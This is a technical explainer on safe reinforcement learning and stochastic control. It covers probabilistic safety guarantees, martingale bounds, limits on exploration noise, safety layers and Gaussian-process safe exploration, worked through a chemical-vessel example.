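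Chen and Paternain look for a compromise between learning from the whole-run safety probability and counting safe steps. The whole-run probability gives the agent a single yes or no per run, so its estimates of how to improve are very noisy. Counting safe steps gives feedback at every step, but the resulting policy is more cautious than necessary. Their method counts the windows of N + 1 consecutive steps in which every step is safe, and requires the expected count to be at least T + 1 − N − δ. They prove that any policy meeting this requirement is safe for the whole run with probability 1 − δ. The method reduces to counting safe steps when the window is one step long, and to the whole-run probability when the window is as long as the run. In six simulated tasks with ball- and car-shaped robots, an intermediate window gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than either extreme.

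A tolerance of 1.2 in 10 million is easy to write down, but whether a controller meets it depends on what the engineer knows about rare disturbances. Suppose the temperature at the next step has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution, the controller must aim about 5.2 standard deviations below the limit, or 0.5 °C. If the engineer knows only the mean and the variance, Mestres and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which requires a distance of

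√((1 − δ)/δ) ≈ 2,939 standard deviations

or 294 °C. Both calculations are correct. Cantelli's inequality allows for every distribution with that mean and variance, including those with extremely rare and enormous jumps, while the normal distribution practically rules such jumps out. Very few plants have the records to settle which is closer to the truth at one step in 8.6 million.

### When the description of the plant may be wrong

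Any probability computed from a model is valid only if the model is correct within its stated error. Mestres and colleagues call a guarantee "single probability" if the engineer knows the mean or variance of the disturbance, and "double probability" if the engineer has only a sample of past disturbances. A sample may by chance contain too few bad disturbances, so a guarantee derived from it holds only with a stated confidence.

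If the model is correct with probability 1 − β, and a correct model gives a whole-run guarantee of 1 − ε, then

P(no violation) ≥ (1 − β)(1 − ε)

A model confidence of 95% and a whole-run guarantee of 99.9% give an overall safety guarantee of 94.9%. Making the controller ten times safer within the model raises the overall guarantee only to 95.0%. A supplier who advertises the 99.9% and mentions the 95% in a footnote therefore leaves nearly all of the risk out of the advertised figure.

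A guarantee based on model confidence does not weaken with every step, as one based on per-step risk does, because a single error in the model affects all steps. It can weaken when the controller replaces its model. If the supplier fits a new model every month from fresh data, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that all twelve models in a year are right is 54%. Some methods avoid this by using confidence bounds that cover every update at once. Such bounds exist for Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict an unknown function and give the uncertainty of the prediction at every point.

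### Spending the allowance on purpose

A whole-run guarantee of 99.9% allows the agent to fail in 0.1% of runs, and an agent that optimises hard may use that allowance. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 25% and otherwise minimises its expected cost, the best policy is to toss a coin and, on heads, deliberately choose the action that always fails.

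An agent that minimises the vessel's energy use could permanently shut off the coolant pump in just under 0.1% of months, because a wrecked vessel uses no energy. An agent rewarded for output has less reason to do this, since a wrecked vessel produces nothing.

Schmid and colleagues regard this kind of trade as acceptable when the violation is reversible, such as an office reaching 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C. But they argue that an airline should not count the fuel saved by a flight that crashes. They therefore minimise the cost of safe runs only, and keep the same required probability of safety. In the example with two actions, always trying to succeed becomes an optimal policy, and the probability of success rises to 50%.

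The calculation must also track whether each run has ever left the safe set and how much it has cost so far. Schmid and colleagues prove that adding this information to the state turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. They tested the approach on a simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely with a probability of 60%. The standard controller sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its successful trips cost 21.8 on average over 1,000 simulations, compared with 19.7 for the new controller. The change removes the reward for failing, but the agent may still take risks up to the permitted failure probability if they lower the cost of successful runs, so an owner who wants fewer failures has to require a higher probability of safety.

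### Why the period must be finite

A guarantee for a whole run needs an end date if the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive level, because the chance of survival then shrinks towards zero. This happens with constant random exploration. At a constant risk of 1.2 in 10 million per step, half of all vessels would fail within 57 years.

Good control cannot always remove this risk. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the controller chooses the next position exactly, but a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation 1 then shifts it. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. Even with the best strategy, which is to aim for the middle, the system has about a 32% chance of leaving the set at each step and about a 2% chance of staying inside for ten steps. If disturbances are unbounded and persistent, a system will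 eventually leave any bounded safe set, though more slowly than in this example, because one disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step.

The argument fails if the disturbances have a maximum size and the controller is strong enough to counteract them. Let h be the safety margin, here 150 °C minus the vessel's temperature. Suppose that the expected margin at the next step is always at least αh, and that the actual margin never falls short of the expected one by more than δ degrees. Cosner and colleagues prove that a vessel that starts within the limit then always satisfies

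h ≥ −δ / (1 − α)

With α = 0.9 and δ = 1 °C, the temperature never exceeds 160 °C, so it never reaches the damage limit of 170 °C. Above the operating limit, the controller removes at least a tenth of the excess at each step on average, which offsets the worst disturbance when the excess is 10 °C. With α = 0.99, the same formula gives a bound of 250 °C, which is useless because it is above the damage limit. The guarantee also depends on δ being a true maximum. If a pump failure can heat the vessel by 15 °C in one step, the guarantee does not cover it, and the remaining risk is that the model is wrong.

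The other option is to reduce the risk over time so that the sum over all steps stays finite. The engineer could allow a 0.05% risk in the first month and halve it every month after that, for a total of 0.1% over all time. An agent can phase out its exploration to match, but a normally distributed disturbance may never weaken. If it doesn't, the controller would have to aim 5.3 standard deviations below the limit in the first month and 7.7 in the 24th. This margin grows indefinitely, so it eventually exceeds the room available in the vessel.

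A third apparent escape rested on a theorem that was later refuted. *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems* (2021) stated that a system under random disturbances would stay safe for all time with probability 1, provided the margin was not expected to shrink faster than in proportion to its own size. Several later papers relied on this theorem. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted it with the example of a point that moves entirely at random along a line and counts as safe while its position is positive. If the margin is the point's position, its expected change is zero, so it meets the condition, but the point sooner or later moves below zero.

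So and colleagues also prove a version that works, which requires the push back towards safety, relative to the variance of the noise, to grow at least as fast as 1/(2h) as the margin h shrinks to zero. A push that grows only like 1/√h is too weak, even though it also becomes infinite at the boundary. The vessel cannot meet this condition because its coolant valve has a maximum opening and its controller acts only every five minutes.

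### Bounding the whole run with Ville's inequality

The union bound requires the engineer to know the probability of very rare events at each step. Another approach uses a stochastic barrier function, which measures how safe the plant is in a given state, and requires only a known bound on the function's expected change per step.

According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), early versions covered unlimited time, while later ones let the measure worsen at a controlled rate but covered only a finite period. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) explains why the relaxation was necessary. The early versions required that the expected level of danger never increase anywhere, and no function can satisfy this on a bounded set where the noise never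 vanishes. The relaxed bounds go back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to controllers that act at fixed intervals, as the vessel's does.

The main tool is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. It concerns a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A gambler's wealth in a casino is an example, since no bet is better than fair. If the quantity W can never be negative, then for any level λ

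P(W ever exceeds λ) ≤ W₀ / λ

A gambler who starts with 1 euro and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever holding more than 100 euros. Suppose many such gamblers play, and each stops on first passing 100 euros. Their average final wealth is still at most 1 euro, because no sequence of these bets can raise it. If more than 1% of them stopped with over 100 euros, the average would exceed 1 euro, since nobody can hold less than zero.

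To apply this to the vessel, let h be a safety margin that is negative outside the safe set and never greater than B. Suppose that the controller keeps the expected margin at the next step at or above αh, for some α slightly below 1. For a run of K steps, define

W_k = α^(−K)·B − α^(−k)·h(s_k)

W_k is a measure of danger that rises as the margin falls. It has the three properties that the proof needs:

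- It is never negative during the run, because h is at most B and α^(−k) is at most α^(−K).
- It is a supermartingale. The expected value of h(s_{k+1}) is at least α·h(s_k), so the expected value of α^(−(k+1))·h(s_{k+1}) is at least α^(−k)·h(s_k), and W is not expected to rise.
- If the vessel leaves the safe set at step k, then h(s_k) is negative and W_k exceeds α^(−K)·B.

The chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is therefore at most the chance that W exceeds α^(−K)·B. Ville's inequality limits this to W₀ divided by α^(−K)·B, which simplifies to

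P(leaving the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − α^K · h(s₀)/B

If the vessel starts with the full margin (h(s₀) = B) and α = 1 − 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.9% for a month, 10% for a year and 88% for 20 years.

The engineer no longer needs the probability of a one-in-8.6-million event, but the condition on the average is strict. With B = 20 °C, the expected margin may fall by at most 0.00002 °C per step. Noise alone can cause a fall this large, because a margin at its maximum can only go down. One solution is to cap the margin, for example by counting every temperature below 130 °C as a full 20 °C of margin. Ordinary fluctuations around 120 °C then do not change h.

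The bound also depends on the starting margin. If the vessel starts with a margin of half of B, the bound is already 50% after one step, even when no disturbance could push the vessel out of the safe set in that step. A poor bound therefore does not show that a controller is dangerous.

Planning for the average disturbance can also overstate the safety margin. Suppose the margin is h = 1 − s² and the noise has standard deviation σ. If a controller aims for s = 0, the planned margin is 1, but the average margin after the noise is 1 − σ². With σ = 0.1 the difference is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the loss per step that α = 1 − 10⁻⁶ allows. Cosner and colleagues (2023) calculate a correction for this error and add it to the controller's safety condition.

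In one simulation, a point mass had to stay inside a square while its ordinary controller pushed it towards the right-hand wall. Over 500 runs, a controller that accounted for the noise left the square less often and by a smaller distance than one that planned for the average disturbance. In another simulation, a four-legged robot walked along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, 50 times with each of three controllers. The controller that accounted for the noise, using estimates from 15 minutes of earlier walking, again had the fewest and smallest violations.

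In these examples the bound was often far above the failure rate in simulation, and the paper describes it as "quite conservative". The bound also assumes that the engineer knows the disturbance distribution exactly, so relying on 15 minutes of walking data again raises the question of how confident the engineer can be in the model.

### Tighter bounds from Freedman's inequality

Ville's inequality uses no information about the size of the disturbances. It gives the same bound for a vessel whose temperature barely moves and for one that jumps by several degrees at every step, if both have the same α, B and starting margin. The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues uses an inequality by David Freedman from 1975 that takes the size into account. It needs two more facts about the margin:

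- The margin never falls short of its expected value by more than δ in one step.
- The variance of the margin at the next step, given the current state, is at most σ².

In return, the margin no longer needs an upper limit B. If the expected margin is at least αh at each step as before, and λ = α^K·h(s₀), the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most H(λ/δ, σ√K/δ), where

H(a, b) = (b² / (a + b²))^(a + b²) · eᵃ

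The quantity b² is the total variance that can build up over the run, measured in units of δ². The bound is small when the starting margin is large compared with the distance the noise can carry the vessel in K steps.

As an example, suppose the vessel starts 20 °C below its limit, the margin can never exceed 40 °C, α is 1 − 10⁻⁶ and no single shortfall is larger than 1 °C. The upper bounds on the chance of leaving the safe set are then:

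| Inequality | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Ville | 50% | 55% |
| Freedman, σ = 0.03 °C | 3 in 10 million | 20% |
| Freedman, σ = 0.1 °C | 12% | 86% |

When the noise is small, Ville's bound for the month is too loose to be useful, while Freedman's is very tight. Over a year, even small disturbances can add up to a large drift, and with the larger σ Freedman's bound is worse than Ville's. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's is at least as good whenever λδ ≥ σ²K and λ ≤ B − δ/0.386. In the table, only the 30-day case with σ = 0.03 °C meets both conditions. The conditions are not necessary, though, and Freedman's bound is also better in two of the other three cases. An engineer who knows all the quantities can compute both bounds and use the lower one.

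Cosner and colleagues compared their bound with simulations of a simple system that keeps 99% of its margin at each step and then receives a random disturbance no larger than 1. They tested three disturbance distributions, with 1,000 samples and up to 400 steps. The bound was higher than the simulated failure rates, as it should be, but often much higher. It was still much more informative than a worst-case analysis, which for this system can only rule out a margin below −100.

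They also simulated a simplified two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle and compared the bound with the results of 5,000 trials. The margin is the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit, so the basic form of Ville's bound does not apply. Freedman's bound still applies, and it weakened gradually as the disturbances grew.

Freedman's inequality in turn excludes normally distributed disturbances, because the shortfall they cause can be arbitrarily large. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) handles this case by returning to Ville's inequality with a different measure of danger. In the derivation above, danger rises linearly as the margin falls. The paper allows nonlinear functions of the margin, including some that work when the margin has no upper limit.

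If danger is the square of the lost margin, (B − h)², a vessel that starts with half its margin has a bound of 25% instead of 50%. With the fourth power, the bound is about 6%. These figures leave out a term that grows with the number of steps, because the controller must also keep the expected danger from rising, or limit how fast it rises. Limiting the rise is harder with a steeper curve, since a single large disturbance adds far more to the average.

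## Limiting exploration with a rough model of the plant

Engineers rarely have an exact model of a plant, but they often have a rough one. For the vessel, a simple heat balance predicts approximately how opening the coolant valve further will change the temperature over the next five minutes. *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model to calculate how much an agent may explore at each step.

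The researchers, from Fujitsu and Keio University in Japan, assume that the agent explores by adding normally distributed noise with mean zero to the action its policy recommends. Their method can work with existing learning algorithms because it only changes the size of the noise and sometimes replaces the action with a cautious one. The noise may be large far from a limit but must be small or zero close to one.

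### What the engineer must know in advance

The method describes the plant as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + G(x_k) u_k + w_k

where x is the state, u the action and w the disturbance. The functions f and G are unknown. Four assumptions make up for this:

- The engineer has a linear model that predicts the next state as Ax + Bu plus the disturbance, with known matrices A and B.
- The engineer knows the largest error this model can make about any limited quantity, over all states and actions.
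- The disturbance follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, and is uncorrelated with the exploration noise.
- The action affects every limited quantity within one step.

The second assumption is the most demanding. It is easy to meet for a pendulum, one of the two systems the researchers simulated. Their linear model leaves out gravity, whose effect is proportional to the sine of the pendulum's angle. A sine never exceeds 1, so the largest possible error can be calculated from the pendulum's length. The error is harder to bound for the vessel, because the heat from the reaction rises steeply with temperature.

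According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, engineers in a working data centre usually know the main physics but lack some coefficients or smaller terms, such as the heat that enters through the walls, and their data cover only a limited range of conditions. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the heat from the walls, but they cannot use records from below 145 °C to set one on the reaction heat at 155 °C.

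The fourth assumption restricts which variables the method can limit. In the pendulum model, a torque changes the speed within one step but the angle only a step later, so this version of the method can limit the speed but not the angle. On the vessel, it could not directly limit the temperature of a thick wall that takes ten minutes to respond to the coolant.

### From a required probability to a limit on the noise

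The temperature at the next step is the sum of four parts: the model's prediction, the model's error, the effect of the exploration noise and the random part of the disturbance. The prediction already includes the average disturbance. Suppose the model's error is at most δ degrees. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of the exploration noise, measured by its effect on the temperature, and σ_w that of the disturbance. Both are normal and uncorrelated, so together they have a standard deviation of

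√(σ_e² + σ_w²)

A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by no more than z standard deviations with a probability q that depends only on z. For q = 99.9%, z is about 3.09. The temperature therefore stays below the limit with at least probability q if

z · √(σ_e² + σ_w²) ≤ limit − prediction − δ

Solving for σ_e gives the largest exploration noise the agent may use:

σ_e ≤ √( ((limit − prediction − δ) / z)² − σ_w² )

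Suppose the vessel's limit is 150 °C, the predicted temperature is 144 °C, the model error is at most 1 °C and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 °C. That leaves a margin of 5 °C for the disturbance and exploration noise combined. Dividing this margin by 3.09 gives a maximum combined standard deviation of 1.62 °C, so the exploration noise may have a standard deviation of up to √(1.62² − 1²) ≈ 1.27 °C. If opening the coolant valve by one more percentage point cools the vessel by 0.5 °C, the agent may vary the valve setting with a standard deviation of up to about 2.5 percentage points.

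A whole-run guarantee of 99.9% for a month requires a much stricter value, about one failure in 10 million at each step. Then z is 5.2, and the total standard deviation may be at most 0.96 °C. The disturbance alone exceeds this, so the agent may not explore at all. It can explore again only if the policy aims for a lower temperature:

| Predicted temperature | Allowed noise at 99.9% per step | Allowed noise at 1 failure in 10 million |
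|---|---|---|
| 130 °C | 6.07 °C | 3.51 °C |
| 140 °C | 2.73 °C | 1.41 °C |
| 144 °C | 1.27 °C | none |

Making the requirement 10,000 times stricter reduces the allowed noise at 130 °C by less than half, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. The last column is valid only if even the rarest disturbances follow that distribution.

### Explore, stay or go back

At each step the controller looks at the current state and the prediction, and does one of three things:

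1. If the plant is within its limits and the formula leaves room for noise, the agent explores with noise no larger than the formula allows.
2. If the plant is within its limits but the formula leaves no room, the controller takes a "stay" action. This action contains no noise and keeps the plant within its limits at the next step with the required probability.
3. If the plant is outside its limits, the controller carries out a planned sequence of "go back" actions. The sequence must bring the plant back within τ steps with a probability of at least ξ.

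*Automatic Exploration Process Adjustment for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane, 2021) presents an earlier version of the method that needs stronger assumptions. It ignores disturbances and assumes that the plant stays within its limits whenever the action is zero. Okawa et al. acknowledge that few systems may behave this way on their own, and suggest adding a simple inner controller that makes them do so. The zero-action assumption is false for the vessel if a zero action means no coolant. The 2022 version instead gives inequalities that the "stay" and "go back" actions must satisfy. These are linear in the actions, so standard linear programming software can look for solutions.

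The promise covers each step separately: at every step k up to the end of the run at step T, the plant is within its limits with a probability of at least η. To keep this promise, the agent must leave the limits less often than η suggests. If an excursion can last τ steps, the chance of finding the plant outside at a given moment can be about τ times the chance of leaving at any one step. Okawa and colleagues prove that

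P(within the limits at step k) ≥ ξᵏ · p^τ

where p is the probability that a plant now within its limits is still within them at the next step. The factor ξᵏ covers returns that fail, and the proof gives no credit for a plant that comes back late. The method then chooses p so that the right-hand side equals η:

p = (η / ξᵏ)^(1/τ)

If there are several limits, the method divides the allowance 1 − p equally among them.

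### A pendulum and a robot arm

Okawa and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum that the agent had to swing up and balance, and on a robot arm with two controlled joints. Both systems had limits on their rotation speeds. The required probability η was 95% per step, with τ = 2 and ξ = 0.9998. The pendulum had one limit for each direction of rotation, and the probability required for each limit comes to 98.7% at the start of an episode and 99.2% at the end.

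For the pendulum, which has a speed limit of 6 radians per second, the noise limit falls as the predicted speed rises. At the start of an episode, the formula allows a random torque with a standard deviation of about 16 newton-metres if the predicted speed is zero. At a predicted speed of 5 it allows about 0.4, and above roughly 5.04 it allows none.

Each experiment had 10 runs of 100 episodes, with 100 steps per episode. The researchers ran the same learning algorithm with the new method and the version that ignored disturbances. Both versions reduced the control cost as training went on, but only the new one kept the systems within their limits at least 95% of the time at every step.

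Both simulations put the older version at a disadvantage. The disturbance to the rotating speeds had a mean five times its standard deviation, so it was mostly a steady push in one direction. The older version did not account for this push, and its "stay" action was to do nothing. The results therefore show that a controller must account for a steady push, but they are weaker evidence of how well the method handles random variation.

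A requirement of 95% per step is also far too weak for the vessel. Multiplying the values of p over the 100 steps of an episode gives a guaranteed probability of only about 13% that the pendulum never exceeds its speed limit. The 1,000 episodes are enough to check a frequency of 95% at each step, but not a failure rate of one in 10 million. Every episode also began with a reset to the same starting state.

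The 2021 simulations show more clearly why the size of the noise should vary. They used 15,000 episodes of 15 steps and a simple system with two state variables, one of which had to stay between −10 and 10. With the noise fixed at a standard deviation of 1, the agent met the 95% requirement but learned slowly. With it fixed at 10, the agent learned efficiently but fell below 95% at some steps. With adjustable noise, which ranged from about 3.4 to 4.4 in the final episode, the agent learned efficiently and met the requirement throughout.

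### Returning from beyond the limit

The "go back" case assumes that the plant can recover from a violation. No sequence of actions can restore a cracked vessel, so ξ would be zero if the engineer used the vessel's damage limit of 170 °C. The formula must therefore use the operating limit of 150 °C, with enough room above it for the return. A normally distributed disturbance could in theory carry the vessel past 170 °C in one step, but with a standard deviation of 1 °C this would take a jump of more than 20 standard deviations.

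The return must also be extremely reliable. The bound contains ξ once for every step since the start, so the method works over T steps only if

ξ > η^(1/T)

For η = 0.99 and the 8,640 steps of a month, ξ must exceed about 0.999999, which allows one failed return in about 860,000.

If damage can happen only when a return fails, this requirement turns a modest per-step guarantee on the operating limit into a strong guarantee on the damage limit for the whole run. With τ = 2, the agent leaves the operating limit in at most 0.5% of steps, or about 43 times a month. If at most one return in 860,000 fails, the chance that any return fails during the month is at most about one in 20,000.

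However, the method does not check that last condition, because its inequality for the "go back" actions constrains only the state at the end of the sequence. A vessel that exceeds the limit at 151 °C and is back at 149 °C some steps later passes the test even if it reached 172 °C in between. The engineer has to check the peak separately, using a model of how the vessel behaves above 150 °C, where the data are poorest.

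Momentum can also carry a vessel past its limit. A vessel at 149 °C whose temperature is rising by 1 °C a minute is within its limit, but full cooling takes ten minutes to stop the rise, so there may be no "stay" action that keeps it there. Because the method accepts any linear inequality, the engineer could instead require that the temperature plus ten times its rise per minute stays below 150. The vessel in this example then scores 159 and counts as already outside the limit, so the return starts earlier.

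### Correcting the action with a learned model

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that learns a linear model from data, without needing the known matrices or the known error bound. It was designed for systems such as data-centre cooling units, where temperatures and pressures must stay below thresholds. The method corrects any action, exploratory or not, that the model predicts would break a limit, instead of limiting the noise.

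The model predicts only the limited quantity c, such as the temperature:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

Here a is the list of action settings, and g(s) measures how strongly each setting affects c in the current state s. A small neural network learns g from records of single steps. The records need not come from one consistent controller, which suits plants that operators have run partly by hand.

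A "safety layer" then replaces the proposed action with the closest action that the model predicts to be safe. If only one limit is at stake at a time, the solution is a short formula:

λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g)), corrected action = a − λg

where C is the limit. Suppose the vessel is at 148 °C. One more percentage point of coolant lowers the next temperature by 0.5 °C, and one more point of feed raises it by 0.2 °C, so g = (−0.5, 0.2). The agent proposes 8 points less coolant and 5 points more feed, which would bring the vessel to 153 °C. The formula gives λ = 3/0.29 ≈ 10.3. The corrected action is 2.8 points less coolant and 2.9 points more feed, with a predicted temperature of exactly 150 °C.

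Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent moved a ball or a spaceship without touching the boundaries. In ten runs of each task, the agents with the layer never broke a limit in the evaluation episodes. Agents penalized for approaching a boundary often broke the limits, whatever the width of the penalty zone. The layer also made learning faster, and only agents with the layer learned the spaceship tasks successfully.

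The paper's one formal result is that the short formula gives the closest action that is safe according to the model, provided such an action exists and at most one limit is active. Proving that the action is safe on the plant would require a bound on the learned model's error, which the paper does not give. The paper also treats the systems as deterministic, or uses the expected value of c if they are not. In the example above, the correction puts the expected temperature exactly on the limit, so a symmetrical disturbance would push the temperature over the limit half the time.

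The researchers deal with this by setting C below the true limit. In the ball tasks, they kept the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, although the boundaries were at 0 and 1. The calculation by Okawa and colleagues could be used to choose this margin. With a model error of at most 1 °C and a disturbance of 1 °C, setting C to 145.9 °C would keep the vessel below 150 °C at the next step with 99.9% probability, as long as the layer can find an action that meets the lower limit. But this calculation requires the error bound and disturbance distribution that the learned approach was meant to do without.

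Collecting the training data is also risky. For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending when time ran out or the agent violated a constraint. The count of zero violations does not include this stage. Choosing a new random action at every step produced a safer layer than holding one random action for a whole episode, although holding the action led to more accurate predictions. Records of cautious operation may therefore produce a model that looks accurate but corrects actions badly.

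A one-step forecast can also mislead. Cold feed may cool the vessel at first and heat it later, when it reacts. A model of the next five minutes would then predict that extra feed lowers the temperature, and the layer would add feed to a vessel close to overheating. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claims to systems in which changing the action over one or a few steps can restore safety.

In later tests by other researchers, the layer did not prevent every violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost rate, which is zero when an agent respects all limits. The layer scored 0.087 on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, and 0.24 on a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. The paper's own method, which learns from experience how likely the agent is to remain safe, scored 0.016 and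 0.003. On a real fruit-picking robot arm, that method still averaged 0.24 collisions per trial over 50 trials. Chen and colleagues state that without a model of the dynamics, nobody can guarantee failure-free training.

### Newer versions from 2025 and 2026

Correcting actions is still a standard proposal. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, lists it among the remedies for reinforcement learning's lack of hard guarantees. The review also warns that a neural network is reliable only within the range of its training data, but produces an output even for a physically impossible state.

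Some recent work replaces the fixed error bound with one that the controller keeps adjusting. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses past prediction errors to set a radius Γ, so that the next state should fall within Γ of the prediction with probability 1 − δ. If the safety margin is the distance to the temperature limit, the controller accepts an action only when the predicted margin exceeds 2Γ. This would help as the vessel ages, because larger errors would increase the required margin. But the proof assumes that the next state keeps falling outside the radius at a rate close to δ, and errors measured at 140 °C may not support that assumption on the first visit to 149 °C.

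*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps a short correction formula but applies it to a learned estimate of safety. One variant combines this estimate with a physics model of the next step. If the model differs from the real system, the correction can push the action in the wrong direction. Another variant directly learns how each action affects safety. It is less sensitive to errors in the physics model, but it can inherit uncertainty from the varied simulations used to train it.

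Researchers also disagree about whether to train the agent with the correction in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares treating the correction as part of the policy with treating it as part of the environment. In both cases, the correction can turn several proposed actions into the same safe action, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which proposal was better.

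Experiments with a simulated drone suggest that the choice between training with the safety layer and adding it afterwards depends on the amount of data. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), the drone reached its goal 102 times when the researchers trained it with the layer on their smallest data set, and 60 times when they added the layer afterwards. With more data, adding it afterwards worked better. With the layer, the drone was never observed touching the walls, but even with the full data set the layer had to correct about two fifths of the policy's proposed actions, so the policy relies heavily on the layer's model being right.

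Other work aims at guarantees for longer periods. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) learns the coefficients of a linear system while it runs, and clips each action to a range it calculates to be safe. Its regret grows with the square root of time, but its safety limits apply to the expected next state, before the random disturbance is added. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on the probability that a system with normally distributed disturbances leaves the safe set within K steps.

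*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) presents the method closest to that of Okawa and colleagues. It also starts from a known linear model and a stabilising controller, but it learns the remaining nonlinear part from data instead of covering it with a constant error bound. The goal is to keep the plant within its limits for the whole period with probability 1 − δ. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) has a similar goal for a nonlinear system that runs without resets, and assumes the disturbance has a known maximum size.

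## Learning the plant's behaviour and widening the safe region

Okawa and colleagues bound everything their linear model leaves out with one constant, so the bound is as large at 120 °C, where the vessel has run for years, as at 149 °C, where it has hardly ever been. An agent can explore further if its error bound shrinks wherever it collects data. Gaussian processes are the usual tool for this. The guarantees they support can cover a whole run, but they depend on a few numbers that somebody must supply before the first measurement.

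### Predicting a setting nobody has tried

Suppose an engineer wants to know which feed rates are safe for the vessel. Let the margin f(x) be 150 °C minus the highest temperature the vessel reaches during a day at feed rate x. A rate is safe if f(x) is at least zero. Each trial takes a day and gives one reading of the margin, with a sensor error whose standard deviation is 1 °C.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which describes what the engineer believes before any trial. Here the prior for the margin at every feed rate is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 °C. The kernel k(x, x′) describes how closely the margins at two feed rates are related. A common choice is

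k(x, x′) = 100 · exp(−(x − x′)² / 200)

For a single feed rate, this gives the prior variance, 100. The correlation between margins is 98% for rates 2 percentage points apart, 61% for 10 points and 1% for 30 points. The length scale, here 10 points, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

After a reading y at feed rate x₁, the rules for normal distributions give a new mean μ and a new spread s for every other rate:

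μ(x) = k(x, x₁) · y / (100 + 1)

s(x)² = 100 − k(x, x₁)² / (100 + 1)

The 1 is the variance of the sensor error. With several readings, a matrix of kernel values replaces the division, but the readings still pull the mean towards themselves and reduce the spread, mostly nearby.

The engineer then draws a confidence band that extends β spreads above and below the mean, and judges a feed rate safe if the lower edge of the band is at least zero. Suppose that at first the engineer knows only that a feed rate of 50% is safe, that a trial at that rate gives a margin of 12 °C, and that β is 3.

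| Feed rate | Mean | Spread | Lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.9 °C | 1.0 °C | 8.9 °C |
| 52% | 11.6 °C | 2.2 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 54% | 11.0 °C | 4.0 °C | −0.9 °C |
| 60% | 7.2 °C | 8.0 °C | −16.7 °C |

One measurement has enlarged the safe set from a single feed rate to every rate between 46.3% and 53.7%. If the agent next tries 53% and measures a margin of 11 °C, the safe set grows to include every rate between about 44.7% and 57.1%.

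### How wide the band has to be

The 3 in this example is a rule of thumb. For a guarantee, the band must contain the true curve at all feed rates and after every trial, and the vessel has one fixed curve, which nobody drew at random from the prior. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a multiplier that achieves this with probability 1 − δ, based on earlier work by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. When the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, it is

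β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

K is the matrix of kernel values between all the settings tried so far. B is an upper bound on the complexity of the true curve, which mathematicians measure with the norm of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains the curves that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel,

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …

and the squared norm of such a curve is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. Gentle curves have a small norm and steep or jagged ones a large norm. A single smooth hump 12 °C high has a norm of 1.2 under the kernel above.

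With one reading and δ = 1%, the square root is 3.7. If the engineer can vouch for B = 2, β is 5.7 and the safe range after the first trial shrinks to 48.2–51.8%. In return, the engineer has a model confidence of 99% that the band is right everywhere and in every future trial.

### Try, update, enlarge

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses the band to choose which setting to try next. It starts with at least one setting the engineer knows is safe. In each round it computes the band and the set of settings judged safe. From that set it picks the settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might add new settings to the set. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

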